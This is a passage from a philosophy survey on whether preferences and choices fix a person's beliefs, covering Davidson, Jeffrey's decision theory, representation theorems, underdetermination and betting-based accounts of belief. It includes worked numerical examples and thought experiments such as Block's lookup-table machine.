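Rabinowicz argues that the proof in Davidson's official story does not work. Distinguishing the two stories does not answer this objection, because if the official story is meant to prove that preferences would be sufficient evidence, the proof has to work.

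Davidson relied on a representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory. The theorem makes two demands on the propositions that a person ranks:

- For every proposition that could be true, there is a stronger one that could be true, as "It is raining and windy" is stronger than "It is raining".
- For any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, a single proposition is equivalent to all of them together.

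Rabinowicz shows, using a proof by the philosopher Sten Lindström, that the sentences of a language cannot meet both demands. Suppose a language has infinitely many simple sentences, and for each one we choose either the sentence or its negation. If a single sentence were equivalent to all our choices together, it would settle everything one can say by combining simple sentences. No consistent sentence could then be stronger, so the language would violate the demand for ever stronger propositions. A language with only finitely many simple sentences fails more obviously, because a speaker would soon reach sentences that nothing could strengthen.

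Jeffrey could avoid the problem because he did not require every proposition to have a sentence that expresses it, but Davidson needed the interpreter to start from sentences and so could not avoid it. Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start", and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept his objection. But Rabinowicz also says that an approximate result might be enough, if someone could prove that the theorem nearly holds for a sufficiently rich language. He thinks such a proof would not be easy and is surprised that Davidson never discussed the problem.

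The objection is a bigger problem for the official proof than for an interpreter. Rabinowicz notes that the theorem uses these demands to prove that suitable credences and desirabilities exist, but does not need them to show how far such numbers are unique. An interpreter may therefore still find numbers that fit all the preferences she has observed, and use them to work out what Ivo means. But she loses the guarantee that a speaker whose preferences obey Jeffrey's rules has such numbers.

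### Sentences as a measuring scale

Davidson thought that interpreting a person resembles measuring an object. When we say that a stick is two metres long, we use a number to record how its length compares with other lengths, but the stick does not contain the number. Similarly, when the interpreter says that Ivo believes it is raining, she uses one of her own sentences to keep track of his state of mind, and no such sentence has to be in his mind.

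Davidson thought the two cases differed in one important way, because everyone can agree about the properties of numbers, but the interpreter has to rely on her own understanding of her sentences and her own standards of what is reasonable. She cannot check those standards against other people's without using them to interpret those people.

Several philosophers began to make this comparison in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) recounts. In *A measurement theoretic account of propositions* (2006), the philosopher Eli Dresner made it the basis of a theory of meaning. Dresner modelled semantics on the way we apply numbers to lengths, and argued that this gives a new and useful account of what propositions are.

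We describe a belief by a proposition, such as that it will rain, and by a number for its strength. In 2014 Dresner asked how the two are related. He thought Davidson's unified theory was a failed attempt to answer this question. In Davidson's procedure, the interpreter first gets the numbers from preferences, and only later gets the propositions, by applying charity to what causes Ivo's credences to change. Dresner proposed treating the numbers and propositions as parts of a single system of measurement that covers meaning, belief and action. He based it on Savage's decision theory, whereas Davidson had used Jeffrey's.

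This change avoids relying on Bolker's theorem, but it creates other problems. Savage's theory is about preferences among acts, which lead to different outcomes depending on the state of the world. It requires a person to have preferences even among acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings a sunny picnic if it rains. Savage's acts also resemble the gambles that Davidson had given up because an interpreter cannot recognize them in advance. Anyone who builds a theory of interpretation on Savage's therefore has to explain how an interpreter can identify the acts a person is choosing between before she understands what he says.

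## Whether choices fix a single set of beliefs

Davidson's interpreter has to work out a speaker's credences from his preferences before she can work out what his words mean. But in Jeffrey's theory, even if she knew all his preferences and they obeyed the theory perfectly, many sets of credences would fit them equally well. Some of these sets would differ on which of two things he thinks more likely.

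### Two descriptions of the same preferences

To see why, multiply a sentence's probability by its desirability and call the result its contribution. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, if two sentences cannot both be true, the contribution of "one or the other" is the sum of their contributions. Their probabilities add up in the same way. A sentence's desirability is its contribution divided by its probability, so Ivo's ranking only compares ratios of these two quantities. We can mix some of the contribution into the probability without disturbing the ranking. For a suitable number *c*, the new probabilities and desirabilities are

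P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (1 + *c* × des(*X*))

des′(*X*) = des(*X*) / (1 + *c* × des(*X*))

Multiplying these together gives P(*X*) × des(*X*) again, so every contribution stays the same. A tautology keeps its probability of 1 and its desirability of 0. The new desirability scale ranks sentences in the same order as the old one, so Ivo's preferences do not change. The only restriction is that 1 + *c* × des(*X*) must stay above 0 for every sentence, since probabilities cannot be negative.

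Suppose exactly one thing will come in Ivo's post today: a letter from his sister (*X*), a bill (*Y*) or a seed catalogue (*Z*). In one description, which we can call sober, his credences in these are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and their desirabilities are 1, −1 and 1/7. Setting *c* to 0.5 gives a hopeful description, in which his credences are 0.45, 0.175 and 0.375. The table lists everything he can rank, from best to worst, with desirabilities to two decimal places.

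| What comes | Sober credence | Sober desirability | Hopeful credence | Hopeful desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Letter or catalogue | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.825 | 0.42 |
| Catalogue | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter or bill | 0.65 | −0.08 | 0.625 | −0.08 |
| Bill or catalogue | 0.70 | −0.43 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Bill | 0.35 | −1 | 0.175 | −2 |

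Both descriptions give the same order. But the sober Ivo thinks a bill slightly more likely than a letter, while the hopeful Ivo thinks a letter more than twice as likely as a bill and dreads the bill more. Any *c* between −1 and 1 would give the same order, so his credence in the letter could be anything between 0 and 0.6.

New evidence does not help decide between the two descriptions if Ivo revises his credences in the standard way. After he learns something, he ranks two sentences as he now ranks the conjunction of each with what he learns, and both descriptions already imply the same ranking of those conjunctions.

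This example only illustrates the theorem, because with so few sentences, numbers that do not come from the formula would also produce the same order. Bolker's theorem is about the richer rankings described earlier, in which every sentence that could be true has a stronger one. For those rankings, apart from changes of unit, only numbers that come from the formula produce the same order. The result would also hold for a machine whose preferences obeyed Jeffrey's rules.

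It also affects the earlier calculation about the weather. We took the desirability of sun to be 2 and of no sun to be −6, and found that Ivo's credence in sun was 0.75. With *c* at 0.1, the same preferences give desirabilities of about 1.67 and −15, and a credence of 0.9.

Preferences still settle some questions about which of two sentences someone thinks more likely. When Ivo ranks two sentences level, the formula multiplies both of their probabilities by the same amount, so their order of probability is the same in every description. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overlook this. They claim that preferences leave the question open for any two logically independent propositions whose contributions are not close to 0. In their example, Karla considers the possibility that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the possibility that it will snow in Copenhagen and she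 will have one. But unless Karla cares which city gets the snow, she will find these equally desirable, and her preferences will show which she thinks more likely. Their conclusion holds for pairs that differ enough in desirability, such as the letter and the bill.

Preferences would fix credences completely if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Ivo. A positive *c* would then give a negative probability to anything bad enough, and a negative *c* would do the same to anything good enough, so *c* would have to be 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such unlimited preferences. They also find it hard to see why having beliefs would require them.

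### Why a bet does not settle the question

We might try to find out what Ivo expects by offering him a choice between a pound if the letter comes and a pound if the bill comes. In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek attributes roughly this test to Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They held that to be more confident of one thing than another is to prefer a dollar bet on the first.

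Suppose Ivo bets on the bill. The sober description explains this easily, since under it he thinks the bill is more likely and an extra pound adds 0.1 to the desirability of either result.

But the hopeful description explains the same choice. If we apply the formula to the results with the pound included, we find that the pound raises the desirability of a letter from 0.67 to about 0.71, and the desirability of a bill from −2 to about −1.64. On this description, Ivo thinks the letter more likely, but he bets on the bill because a pound is worth much more to him on a day when he has a bill to pay.

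The bet therefore reveals his credences only if we already know how much the pound is worth to him in each case. Ramsey could have measured this with gambles on a coin whose result Ivo did not care about, and Savage assumed that a prize has the same value whatever else is true. Jeffrey's theory assumes neither that there is such a coin nor that a prize's value stays the same, which makes it more realistic about what people value but means that their preferences fix less about what they believe.

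Savage's assumption that a prize has the same value in every circumstance can also lead to the wrong credences. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out that someone could maximize expected utility and meet a theorem's conditions on preference while valuing the same prize differently in different circumstances. The theorem would still assign her a single set of credences, but these might differ from the ones she actually has.

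### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson treat the problem with Jeffrey's theory as part of a larger one. They argue that any existing decision theory their ideal interpreter might use to work out Karla's beliefs has at least one of three faults:

- **Underdetermination:** Karla's preferences fit several sets of credences that disagree about what is likelier.
- **Inapplicability:** The theory makes demands on preferences that no ordinary person comes close to meeting.
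- **Inaccessibility:** The theory relies on preferences or other attitudes that the interpreter could not discover from physical facts.

They assume there is a fact about what Karla believes. If the physical facts and the principles of interpretation fit two different answers, nothing rules out a person who is physically just like her but believes something else.

For Davidson, underdetermined beliefs would lead to underdetermined meanings. Suppose that Ivo holds a sentence true when his credence in it is above two-thirds. On the sober description, his credence is 0.70 in the sentence that means "no letter will come" and 0.65 in the sentence that means "no bill will come", so he holds only the first true. On the hopeful description, these credences are 0.55 and 0.825, so he holds only the second true. An interpreter who tries to translate him so that as many as possible of the sentences he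 holds true are in fact true will start from different evidence in the two cases, and may translate him differently. She also has no way to know that the threshold is two-thirds. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, people may be very confident that a lottery ticket will lose without accepting outright that it will.

Savage's theory avoids underdetermination but requires too much of people's preferences. Karla must rank constant acts, which have the same outcome however the world turns out. If she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have a preference about an act whose outcome is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. In 2018 Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that a theory like Savage's can work with only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this still requires preferences about impossible acts. They also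 see a problem of inaccessibility, because the theorist lists the states and outcomes, and Karla may divide up the world differently.

In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) thinks that the problem of constant acts depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If someone cared about only two or three things, there might well be, for each of them, a possible act that guaranteed it. But he admits that most people care about too many things for this to rescue Savage's assumption.

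In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce kept Jeffrey's theory but added comparisons of confidence as a separate attitude. If we know that Ivo is more confident of the bill than of the letter, we can reject the hopeful description, and enough comparisons of this kind leave only one set of credences. But the interpreter cannot get these comparisons from Ivo's preferences. Joyce did not intend her to, because he did not think belief reduces to preference.

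Jeffrey also did not think that choices fix a single set of beliefs. Konek illustrates the view with two people in a state of nirvana, who are indifferent between every prospect and the way things are but disagree about what is likely. In Jeffrey's theory, everything has a desirability of 0 for both of them, so their preferences contain no information about their credences.

Bradley had proposed a different solution in 1998, adding preferences among conditional sentences. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Enough preferences of this kind fix a single set of credences.

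Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that we can observe Karla choosing between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Davidson's interpreter could offer her the sentences themselves, but would first have to know which word means "if". The test that picked out "nuk" works only for words that form sentences whose truth depends solely on whether their parts are true. In Bradley's theory, "if" is not such a word, so the test could not identify it.

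This objection seems less decisive than the one to Joyce. The interpreter could guess that some word means "if" and check whether Karla's preferences fit Bradley's rules, much as Rabinowicz suggests testing the guess about "nuk". Nobody has shown that this would identify the right word, but the trilemma doesn't rule it out.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think a future theory is unlikely to escape the trilemma because the requirements conflict. Conditions weak enough for every believer to meet fix only the products of probability and utility, while stronger conditions exclude ordinary people or depend on facts about their minds. Ramsey's own theory, for example, yields a single set of credences, but it requires infinitely many outcomes and relies on gambles that the interpreter cannot recognize until she understands the language.

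### From a description to a belief

Even if someone solved the problem, so that a person's preferences fitted exactly one set of credences and utilities, it would not follow that the person had those credences. In these theorems, the probabilities are unique only on the assumption that the person maximizes expected utility. Without this assumption, other descriptions of the person could fit the same preferences.

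The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that different sets of beliefs can fit the same choices. In his example, belief is measured on a scale from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so each probability is multiplied by 9 and then increased by 1. Nora's credence of 0.25 that her train will be late becomes 3.25, and her credence of 0.75 that it won't becomes 7.75. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so the new numbers break the laws of probability. If we also change the decision rule to convert the numbers back before weighting the outcomes, Nora will make the same choices.

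Zynda's numbers preserve the order of Nora's beliefs and the comparisons between differences, so one could answer that he has only changed the units. This is a good reply if his example is meant to show that Nora might believe something else. But it does not help anyone who hopes to discover from her choices that her beliefs obey the laws of probability, because whether they do depends partly on how we describe them.

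Meacham and Weisberg make the stronger claim that a person who fits the description may have quite different beliefs from those it assigns. They point out that we could represent a cash machine as a human bank clerk, but that would not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, receives a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the beliefs he had before the blow.

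Someone who thinks beliefs consist in dispositions to choose would deny that a blow could have this effect. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it adds an assumption to the theorem. They then ask whether the assumption is meant as a factual claim about people or as a definition.

As a factual claim, the strongest version is that people's preferences meet the theorem's conditions and that the resulting numbers are their credences and utilities. Besides the laboratory evidence, Meacham and Weisberg cite everyday behaviour against this. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. They also doubt that preference alone could determine belief, since beliefs are also connected to fear, anger, perception and memory. Plenty of people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave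 the room rather than brush one off a desk. One could always credit them with unusual utilities, but then "utility" would mean only whatever is left of a preference once belief is taken out.

On a weaker version, the theorem is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg object that other theories of choice, such as the successors to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory, fit people's behaviour better at the same level of abstraction. This objection is less serious than it seems, because a theory that predicts choices better does not necessarily measure beliefs better. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, prospect theory infers "decision weights" from choices but does not specify which credences they correspond to. But Meacham and Weisberg also object that an approximate connection cannot supply the precise definition of credence that the theorem was supposed to provide.

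The alternative claim, that the theorem would give people's credences if their preferences met its conditions, does not establish what anyone actually believes. We also have no evidence about people whose preferences meet those conditions.

Treating the assumption as a definition avoids all these factual problems. But most people would then have no degrees of belief in the defined sense, because their preferences violate the conditions. The advice to maximize expected utility would also become empty, since anyone with degrees of belief and utilities in this sense would already be following it. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat degrees of belief and utility as theoretical concepts that start from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and to let psychologists find out how they work.

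### Davidson's comparison with temperature

Davidson expected that interpretation could produce more than one answer. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that he compared this to temperature, which people can record in Fahrenheit or centigrade without disagreeing about the weather. He treated the extra freedom in Jeffrey's theory as only a small departure from the temperature case.

The comparison with temperature scales fits Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 better than it fits the example of Ivo's post. Both temperature scales give the same answer about which of two days is warmer, but the sober and hopeful descriptions give different answers about whether Ivo thinks a letter or a bill is more likely.

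Davidson could answer that there is no further fact that one description gets right and another gets wrong. Marcia Cavell reports in her introduction to his essays that he argued similarly about comparing different people's interests. Such comparisons have to rely on the interpreter's own values, but that would make them subjective only if we had some other concept of what beliefs and desires are really like, and we do not.

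Jeffrey called a more general version of this position "the primacy of practical reason", though he did not accept it. As Konek explains, it holds that preference is what is real, so belief states that go with the same ranking of propositions are the same state. If this is right, Ivo has one state of mind that we can describe in two ways, and it is neither true nor false that he thinks the bill more likely. This position is consistent, but it leaves out the definite opinions people often have about which of two things is more likely, and these were part of what Ramsey wanted to measure.

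### Lewis's further constraints

Lewis wanted to keep such facts, so he looked for more constraints on interpretation. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he required an interpretation to make sense of what a person does and to give her beliefs that are reasonable in light of her evidence. He accepted indeterminacy where someone's mind is unsettled, as with a compulsive thief's confused desires. If any more serious indeterminacy remained, he concluded that we had not yet found all the constraints.

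By 1983 Lewis was arguing that even a person's choices and evidence together would not be enough. Elliott reconstructs his argument with numbers, which we can apply to an example. Suppose that three possibilities agree about everything Ivo will ever experience or do, and differ only over whether a distant planet has no life, only plants, or animals too. A sensible interpretation gives them these credences and values:

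- no life: credence 0.1, value 3
- only plants: credence 0.2, value 6
- animals: credence 0.3, value 9

On a twisted interpretation, Ivo has a credence of 0.3 in each of the first two possibilities and values each at 7, while he has a credence of 0 in the last and values it at 5. On both interpretations, the three possibilities have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Nothing Ivo does or sees could show which interpretation is right. The philosopher Robert Williams has described even stranger "bubble" interpretations, on which a person gives very low credence to events outside her immediate surroundings and does not care about them.

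Lewis proposed excluding the less reasonable interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter cannot apply this test at the start. To decide what it would be reasonable for Karla to believe, he must know what evidence she has and how strongly she already connected it with other things, and these are facts about her mind.

As Elliott presents Lewis's theory, an interpreter compares complete schemes, each of which assigns beliefs and desires to all of a person's physical states at once. The best scheme is the one that best fits the effects of evidence on those states and the behaviour they cause, while giving the person reasonable attitudes. The objection would be decisive if the interpreter had to find Karla's beliefs before judging them, but he does not need to know her earlier credences beforehand, because each scheme supplies its own. He still needs to know what evidence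 her senses give her, and Elliott admits that a purely physical account of this requires a lot more work.

Elliott also finds a gap before the representation theorems apply. The theorems start from a complete ranking of options, but physical facts supply only what a person does and what she would do with different evidence. If Karla orders soup from a menu of four dishes, we learn that she likes soup best but not how she ranks the other three. To find out, we would have to see what she orders when the soup is unavailable and nothing else has changed. But she would learn that it was unavailable through some particular experience, such as a waiter's apology or a smell of burning, and this might change what she thought of the other dishes. So her choices may not fix even the preferences that the theorems start from.

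Lewis can more easily meet the demand that ordinary people satisfy the theory. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, stresses that Lewis never thought believers had to be ideally rational. Lewis thought the usual models of rational choice describe standards that people would like to meet and only roughly do. Everyday psychology requires only that people be rational enough for their beliefs, desires and actions mostly to make sense. This largely answers the objection that the theory does not apply to ordinary people, because a theory can describe believers in general without fitting any of them exactly. But looser standards allow more interpretations, which makes underdetermination worse.

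Williams proposes a stronger constraint, that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person responds best to reasons. Responding well to reasons requires beliefs and desires that are sensible as well as consistent. In *Reply to Dickie*, he applies this to interpretations that assign bizarre meanings to a person's concepts so that the errors cancel out. A bizarre property cannot feature in a genuine explanation of what she observes, so interpreting her as thinking about such properties means interpreting her as responding less well to her evidence.

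The same principle could decide between the two descriptions of Ivo. If the electricity company has just sent him a reminder and his sister rarely writes, the sober description makes him more reasonable, so on this principle it is correct. This is a sensible first guess about a stranger, but some people do think wishfully. A man who really had the hopeful credences would rank everything exactly as the sober Ivo does, so on Williams's principle he would be sober too. Hattiangadi has argued separately that Williams's proposal still leaves beliefs underdetermined.

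## Whether beliefs and choices can come apart

The story of Sherlock Holmes's injury will not persuade anyone who thinks that beliefs are dispositions to choose, but other philosophers have looked for cases that are harder to deny. In some of these, a person's beliefs do not show in her choices. In another, a machine behaves sensibly although it seems to believe nothing.

### The monk who wants nothing

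In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. He gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, not K2, but he would not care whether he won a bet on it. They argued that if we can coherently conceive of such a monk, any account that ties the concept of belief to preference is wrong.

Eriksson and Hájek used this case, among others, against most existing accounts of degrees of belief. On the betting account, which de Finetti defended, a degree of belief is the rate at which a person would bet, and no rate suits the monk better than any other. Patrick Maher, an interpretivist, held that a person's degrees of belief are those assigned by the interpretation that makes the best sense of her preferences. But the monk's indifference makes equally good sense whether he is sure of Everest or of K2. Functionalists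 who define belief partly by its effects on choice seem to have a similar problem, since the monk's beliefs have no such effects. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a primitive concept, which we understand through our best theory of rational belief and decision but cannot define in simpler terms.

One reply is that nobody could be indifferent to everything, since even a monk would rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, thinks this reply achieves little, because the same problem arises for people with ordinary preferences. Ivo's preferences, for example, fit both the sober credences and the hopeful ones.

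Lewis's interpretivism also takes account of how a person's preferences would change if she learned something new. This does not distinguish between two monks who have different beliefs, because both would stay indifferent whatever they learned. Elliott instead asks what each monk would prefer if his beliefs stayed the same and his desires changed.

Suppose one monk, Zee, believes to degree 0.2 that it will rain, and another, Zed, believes it to degree 0.8. If both valued A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.2, Zee would be indifferent between C and a gamble that gives A if it rains and B if it does not. Zed would prefer the gamble, which would be worth 0.8 to him.

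The same test would distinguish the two descriptions of Ivo. Suppose he came to like letters and bills equally, and both more than catalogues. If he had the sober credences, he would rank "bill or catalogue" above "letter or catalogue", because he would see a 50% chance of getting something better than a catalogue from the first and about a 46% chance from the second. If he had the hopeful credences, he would put those chances at about 32% and 55%, so he would rank the two the other way round.

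To use this test, we have to know what to hold fixed while the desires change. Elliott imagines a transparent robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An observer works out which preferences the robot would have if the belief compartment stayed in one state while the desire compartment went through all its possible states. Elliott argues that on any theory close to expected utility theory, different sets of credences would produce different collections of preferences. Each state of the belief compartment would therefore fit at most one set of credences.

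This is a good answer to the claim that the monk refutes every account that ties belief to preference. But a behaviourist cannot use it, because it relies on what the monk would choose if he had other desires and *the same beliefs*. To define belief without mentioning beliefs, we would have to identify an inner state that stays the same when his desires change. The monk's belief is then a state that would guide his choices if he wanted anything, rather than a pattern in the choices he is now disposed to make.

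### When the offer of a bet changes the belief

Bets can be a poor measure of belief even when a person has ordinary desires and doesn't mind gambling. Ramsey noticed that offering someone a bet might change their opinion. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that we therefore cannot define a degree of belief as a betting rate. A betting rate is the price of a bet divided by the prize, when the person would willingly take either side.

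Nora believes to degree 0.25 that her train will be late. On the betting definition, she should be willing to buy or sell, for £2.50, a ticket that pays £10 if it is late. (We can suppose that she values small sums of money in proportion to their size.) But suppose a stranger on the platform offers to sell her the ticket, and she suspects that he knows something about the train. She thinks he would be three times as likely to make this offer if the train were on time as he would if it were late. Her degree of belief that it will be late, given the offer, is then

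(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3) = 0.1

so she would pay at most £1. If the stranger instead offers to buy such a ticket from her, she might think this offer three times as likely if the train were late. Her degree of belief would then be

(0.25 × 3) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.5

and she would ask for at least £5. There is no price at which she would both buy and sell, so she has no betting rate for a late train, even though she had a definite opinion about it before the stranger spoke.

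Making a bet can also affect whether the person wins it. Someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight might lie awake if she bet on it. Bets on one's own actions cause a different problem, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson take from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose Nora would give up £2 to take the bus home instead of walking. She would still pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if she walks, because she could walk and come out £3 ahead. But she would not pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if she walks, although the ratio of price to prize is the same as for the first ticket.

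Spohn concluded that people have no degrees of belief about actions they are currently deciding on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that his argument would apply to all of a person's future actions, though people surely have opinions about some of those.

According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, the highest rate at which Nora would bet on a proposition is roughly her degree of belief that it would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity. This matches her present degree of belief in the proposition only if neither the opportunity nor the bet would affect how likely she thinks it is.

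They also consider bets that reveal something about the person who accepts them. For example, someone who bets that she is not a gambler gives herself some evidence that she is one. Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect her decision. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only what the bet would cause, and one bet would not turn her into a gambler.

The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb replied that simple cases like the stranger's offer do not undermine the betting account, because Nora's bets match the belief she has after hearing the offer. But the offer was supposed to reveal what she believed beforehand. A more promising reply is that Nora is like a wire in a circuit with a breaker. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but the touch would trip the breaker and stop the wire from conducting. Philosophers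 call such a disposition finkish. Nora might similarly be disposed to buy the ticket for £2.50, but lose this disposition when someone offers it to her.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive but doubt that it works. It is easy to accept a disposition that occasionally disappears when we test it, but they think it is less clear that a disposition exists if testing usually interferes with it. Even if it exists, we can't discover it by observing bets, and being able to do so was the main reason for defining belief by bets.

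Richard Bradley's version of Ramsey's method avoids interference because it involves no offers, but it relies on what Nora says she prefers, so it does not help a behaviourist.

### People who never show what they feel

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had described a similar gap between pain and behaviour in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it, but have learned never to wince or cry out. They still calmly admit to being in pain, so a behaviourist could count this as pain behaviour. Putnam therefore imagined "super-super-spartans", who have stopped talking about pain and pretend not to know what it is. If they are in pain but have no disposition to show it, pain cannot be such a disposition.

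We can construct a similar case for belief. Suppose everyone in a kingdom thinks the king is an impostor, but is so horrified by disloyalty that they would never say so or act on it. Even in secret, they would bet that he is the rightful king. They are disposed to make the same choices as people who believe he is.

A behaviourist could reply that the secret doubters would choose differently if they lost their horror of disloyalty. They probably would, but their new choices would reveal their present belief only if that belief stayed the same when the horror disappeared. The behaviourist again has to mention belief to say which change of desire is relevant.

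Putnam compared pain to a disease such as polio. Doctors first recognized polio by its symptoms, but the disease causes those symptoms, and someone can have it without them. Similarly, the subjects' belief may be whatever would normally cause people to act as if the king were an impostor. A functionalist can still recognize the belief by its other effects. For example, a subject who thinks the king is an impostor may conclude that the rightful heir is somewhere else and worry about what will happen if the heir returns.

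### A machine that looks up its answers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible typed conversations of limited length without thinking. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could discuss the weather as well as a person, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

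Nobody could build this machine, because even if a person could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ sequences of messages. But behaviourism, as Block understood it, is a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is possible only in principle can still be a counterexample.

A table of choices between gambles would be much smaller. A set of 1,000 gambles has 499,500 pairs, and an ordinary computer could store the gamble that Nora would choose from each pair. If we applied Ramsey's formula to the computer's choices, it would follow that the computer believed to degree 0.25 that the train would be late, even though the computer does not keep track of trains in any way.

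If the station announced that the train was cancelled, Nora would choose differently and the computer would not, so one might object that it does not really share her dispositions. But its programmers could add entries for every announcement she might hear, in every possible order. With this enormous table, the computer would be disposed to choose exactly as she does.

A behaviourist could consistently accept that this computer has Nora's beliefs, but that ignores a difference in how the choices come about. If Nora becomes more confident that the train will be late, this one change affects whether she calls a taxi, what she tells her sister and which gambles she prefers. In the computer, each choice has its own entry, and someone could change one entry without affecting the others. A functionalist can therefore deny that the computer has a belief about the train, because no single state in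 it affects all these choices as Nora's belief does.

### What decision theory describes

Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether the credences and utilities in decision theory are real mental states or only a way of describing choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view mentalism and the second behaviourism. They defend mentalism, mainly against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer held that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and that theories that predict the same choices have the same content.

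Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Other sciences have often found new kinds of evidence, and economists could use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains. Beliefs might still be unobservable, but so are electrons, and we accept that electrons exist because our best physical theories require them.

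The comparison with electrons is a good answer to anyone who thinks only observable things are real, but it does not show that people have the exact credences a decision theory assigns to them. Expected utility theory is only roughly true of people, and Jeffrey's theory fits Ivo's preferences equally well with either set of credences. Dietrich and List's point about evidence is more useful here, because a mentalist can ask Ivo whether he thinks a letter or a bill is more likely.

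Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers mentalism when we use the theory to describe people, but argues that we need the behavioural reading when we use it to say what they ought to do. The representation theorems provide a possible reason. If utilities only summarize a person's preferences, then advising her to maximize expected utility amounts to advising her to keep her preferences consistent. If utilities measure how strongly she wants things, she could have consistent preferences without maximizing the average of those strengths, and the theorems would not show that she should maximize it.

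A common objection to the behavioural reading is that we cannot describe someone's choices without mentioning her beliefs. If Karla puts salt in her coffee because she thinks it is sugar, it does not follow that she prefers salty coffee. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need some facts about a person's mind to say what options she is choosing between, but argues that they can still treat preferences as essentially behavioural.

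Another objection is that a pattern in Karla's choices cannot explain those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. She recommends a view on which we can explain many different choices by bringing them under one pattern. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent philosophical defences of the behavioural reading all fail.

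Even if Thoma is right about preference, her defence does not extend to belief. Ramsey's method measures Nora's belief about the train by her choice of a gamble, which works only if we already know she thinks the gamble pays if the train is late. An interpretivist can solve this problem by assigning all her beliefs together, but someone who wants to define belief by choice alone cannot.

### Which definitions survive

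Russell's point about beliefs that produce no action already rules out defining belief by actual choices. These cases are more useful for testing definitions based on dispositions and on causal role.

| Case | Belief as a disposition to choose | Belief as a state with a causal role |
|---|---|---|
| The monk | Fails, because he is indifferent whatever he believes. | Survives, if the state would guide his choices when combined with desires. |
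| The stranger's offer | Fails if the disposition is to accept bets. | Survives, because the belief is only one cause of accepting a bet. |
| The king's subjects | Fails, because they choose as believers in the king would. | Survives, because their belief has other causes and effects. |
| The table of choices | Fails, because it credits the computer with Nora's beliefs. | Survives, because no single state in the computer plays the role of her belief. |

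A causal-role account has to specify which causes and effects matter. Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that beliefs have two main roles, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out in 2001 that beliefs also affect behaviour in ways that have nothing to do with weighing up options. For example, an athlete may perform badly because she has little confidence of succeeding. Christensen thought it suspicious to pick one of these many connections as the definition of belief.

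Elliott agrees that the other roles matter but gives the link with preference the most weight. In his simplified model, belief has three roles with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state counts as a belief if the weights of the roles it fills add up to at least 4. If guiding preferences has a weight of 3, a belief must fill that role and at least one other. To support this weighting, he describes a child who has no evidence that there is a werewolf in the closet but acts as if there is one. We say that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to care more about how a belief affects action than about whether it fits the evidence. Elliott also thinks that only the link with preference satisfactorily explains why we can measure beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1.

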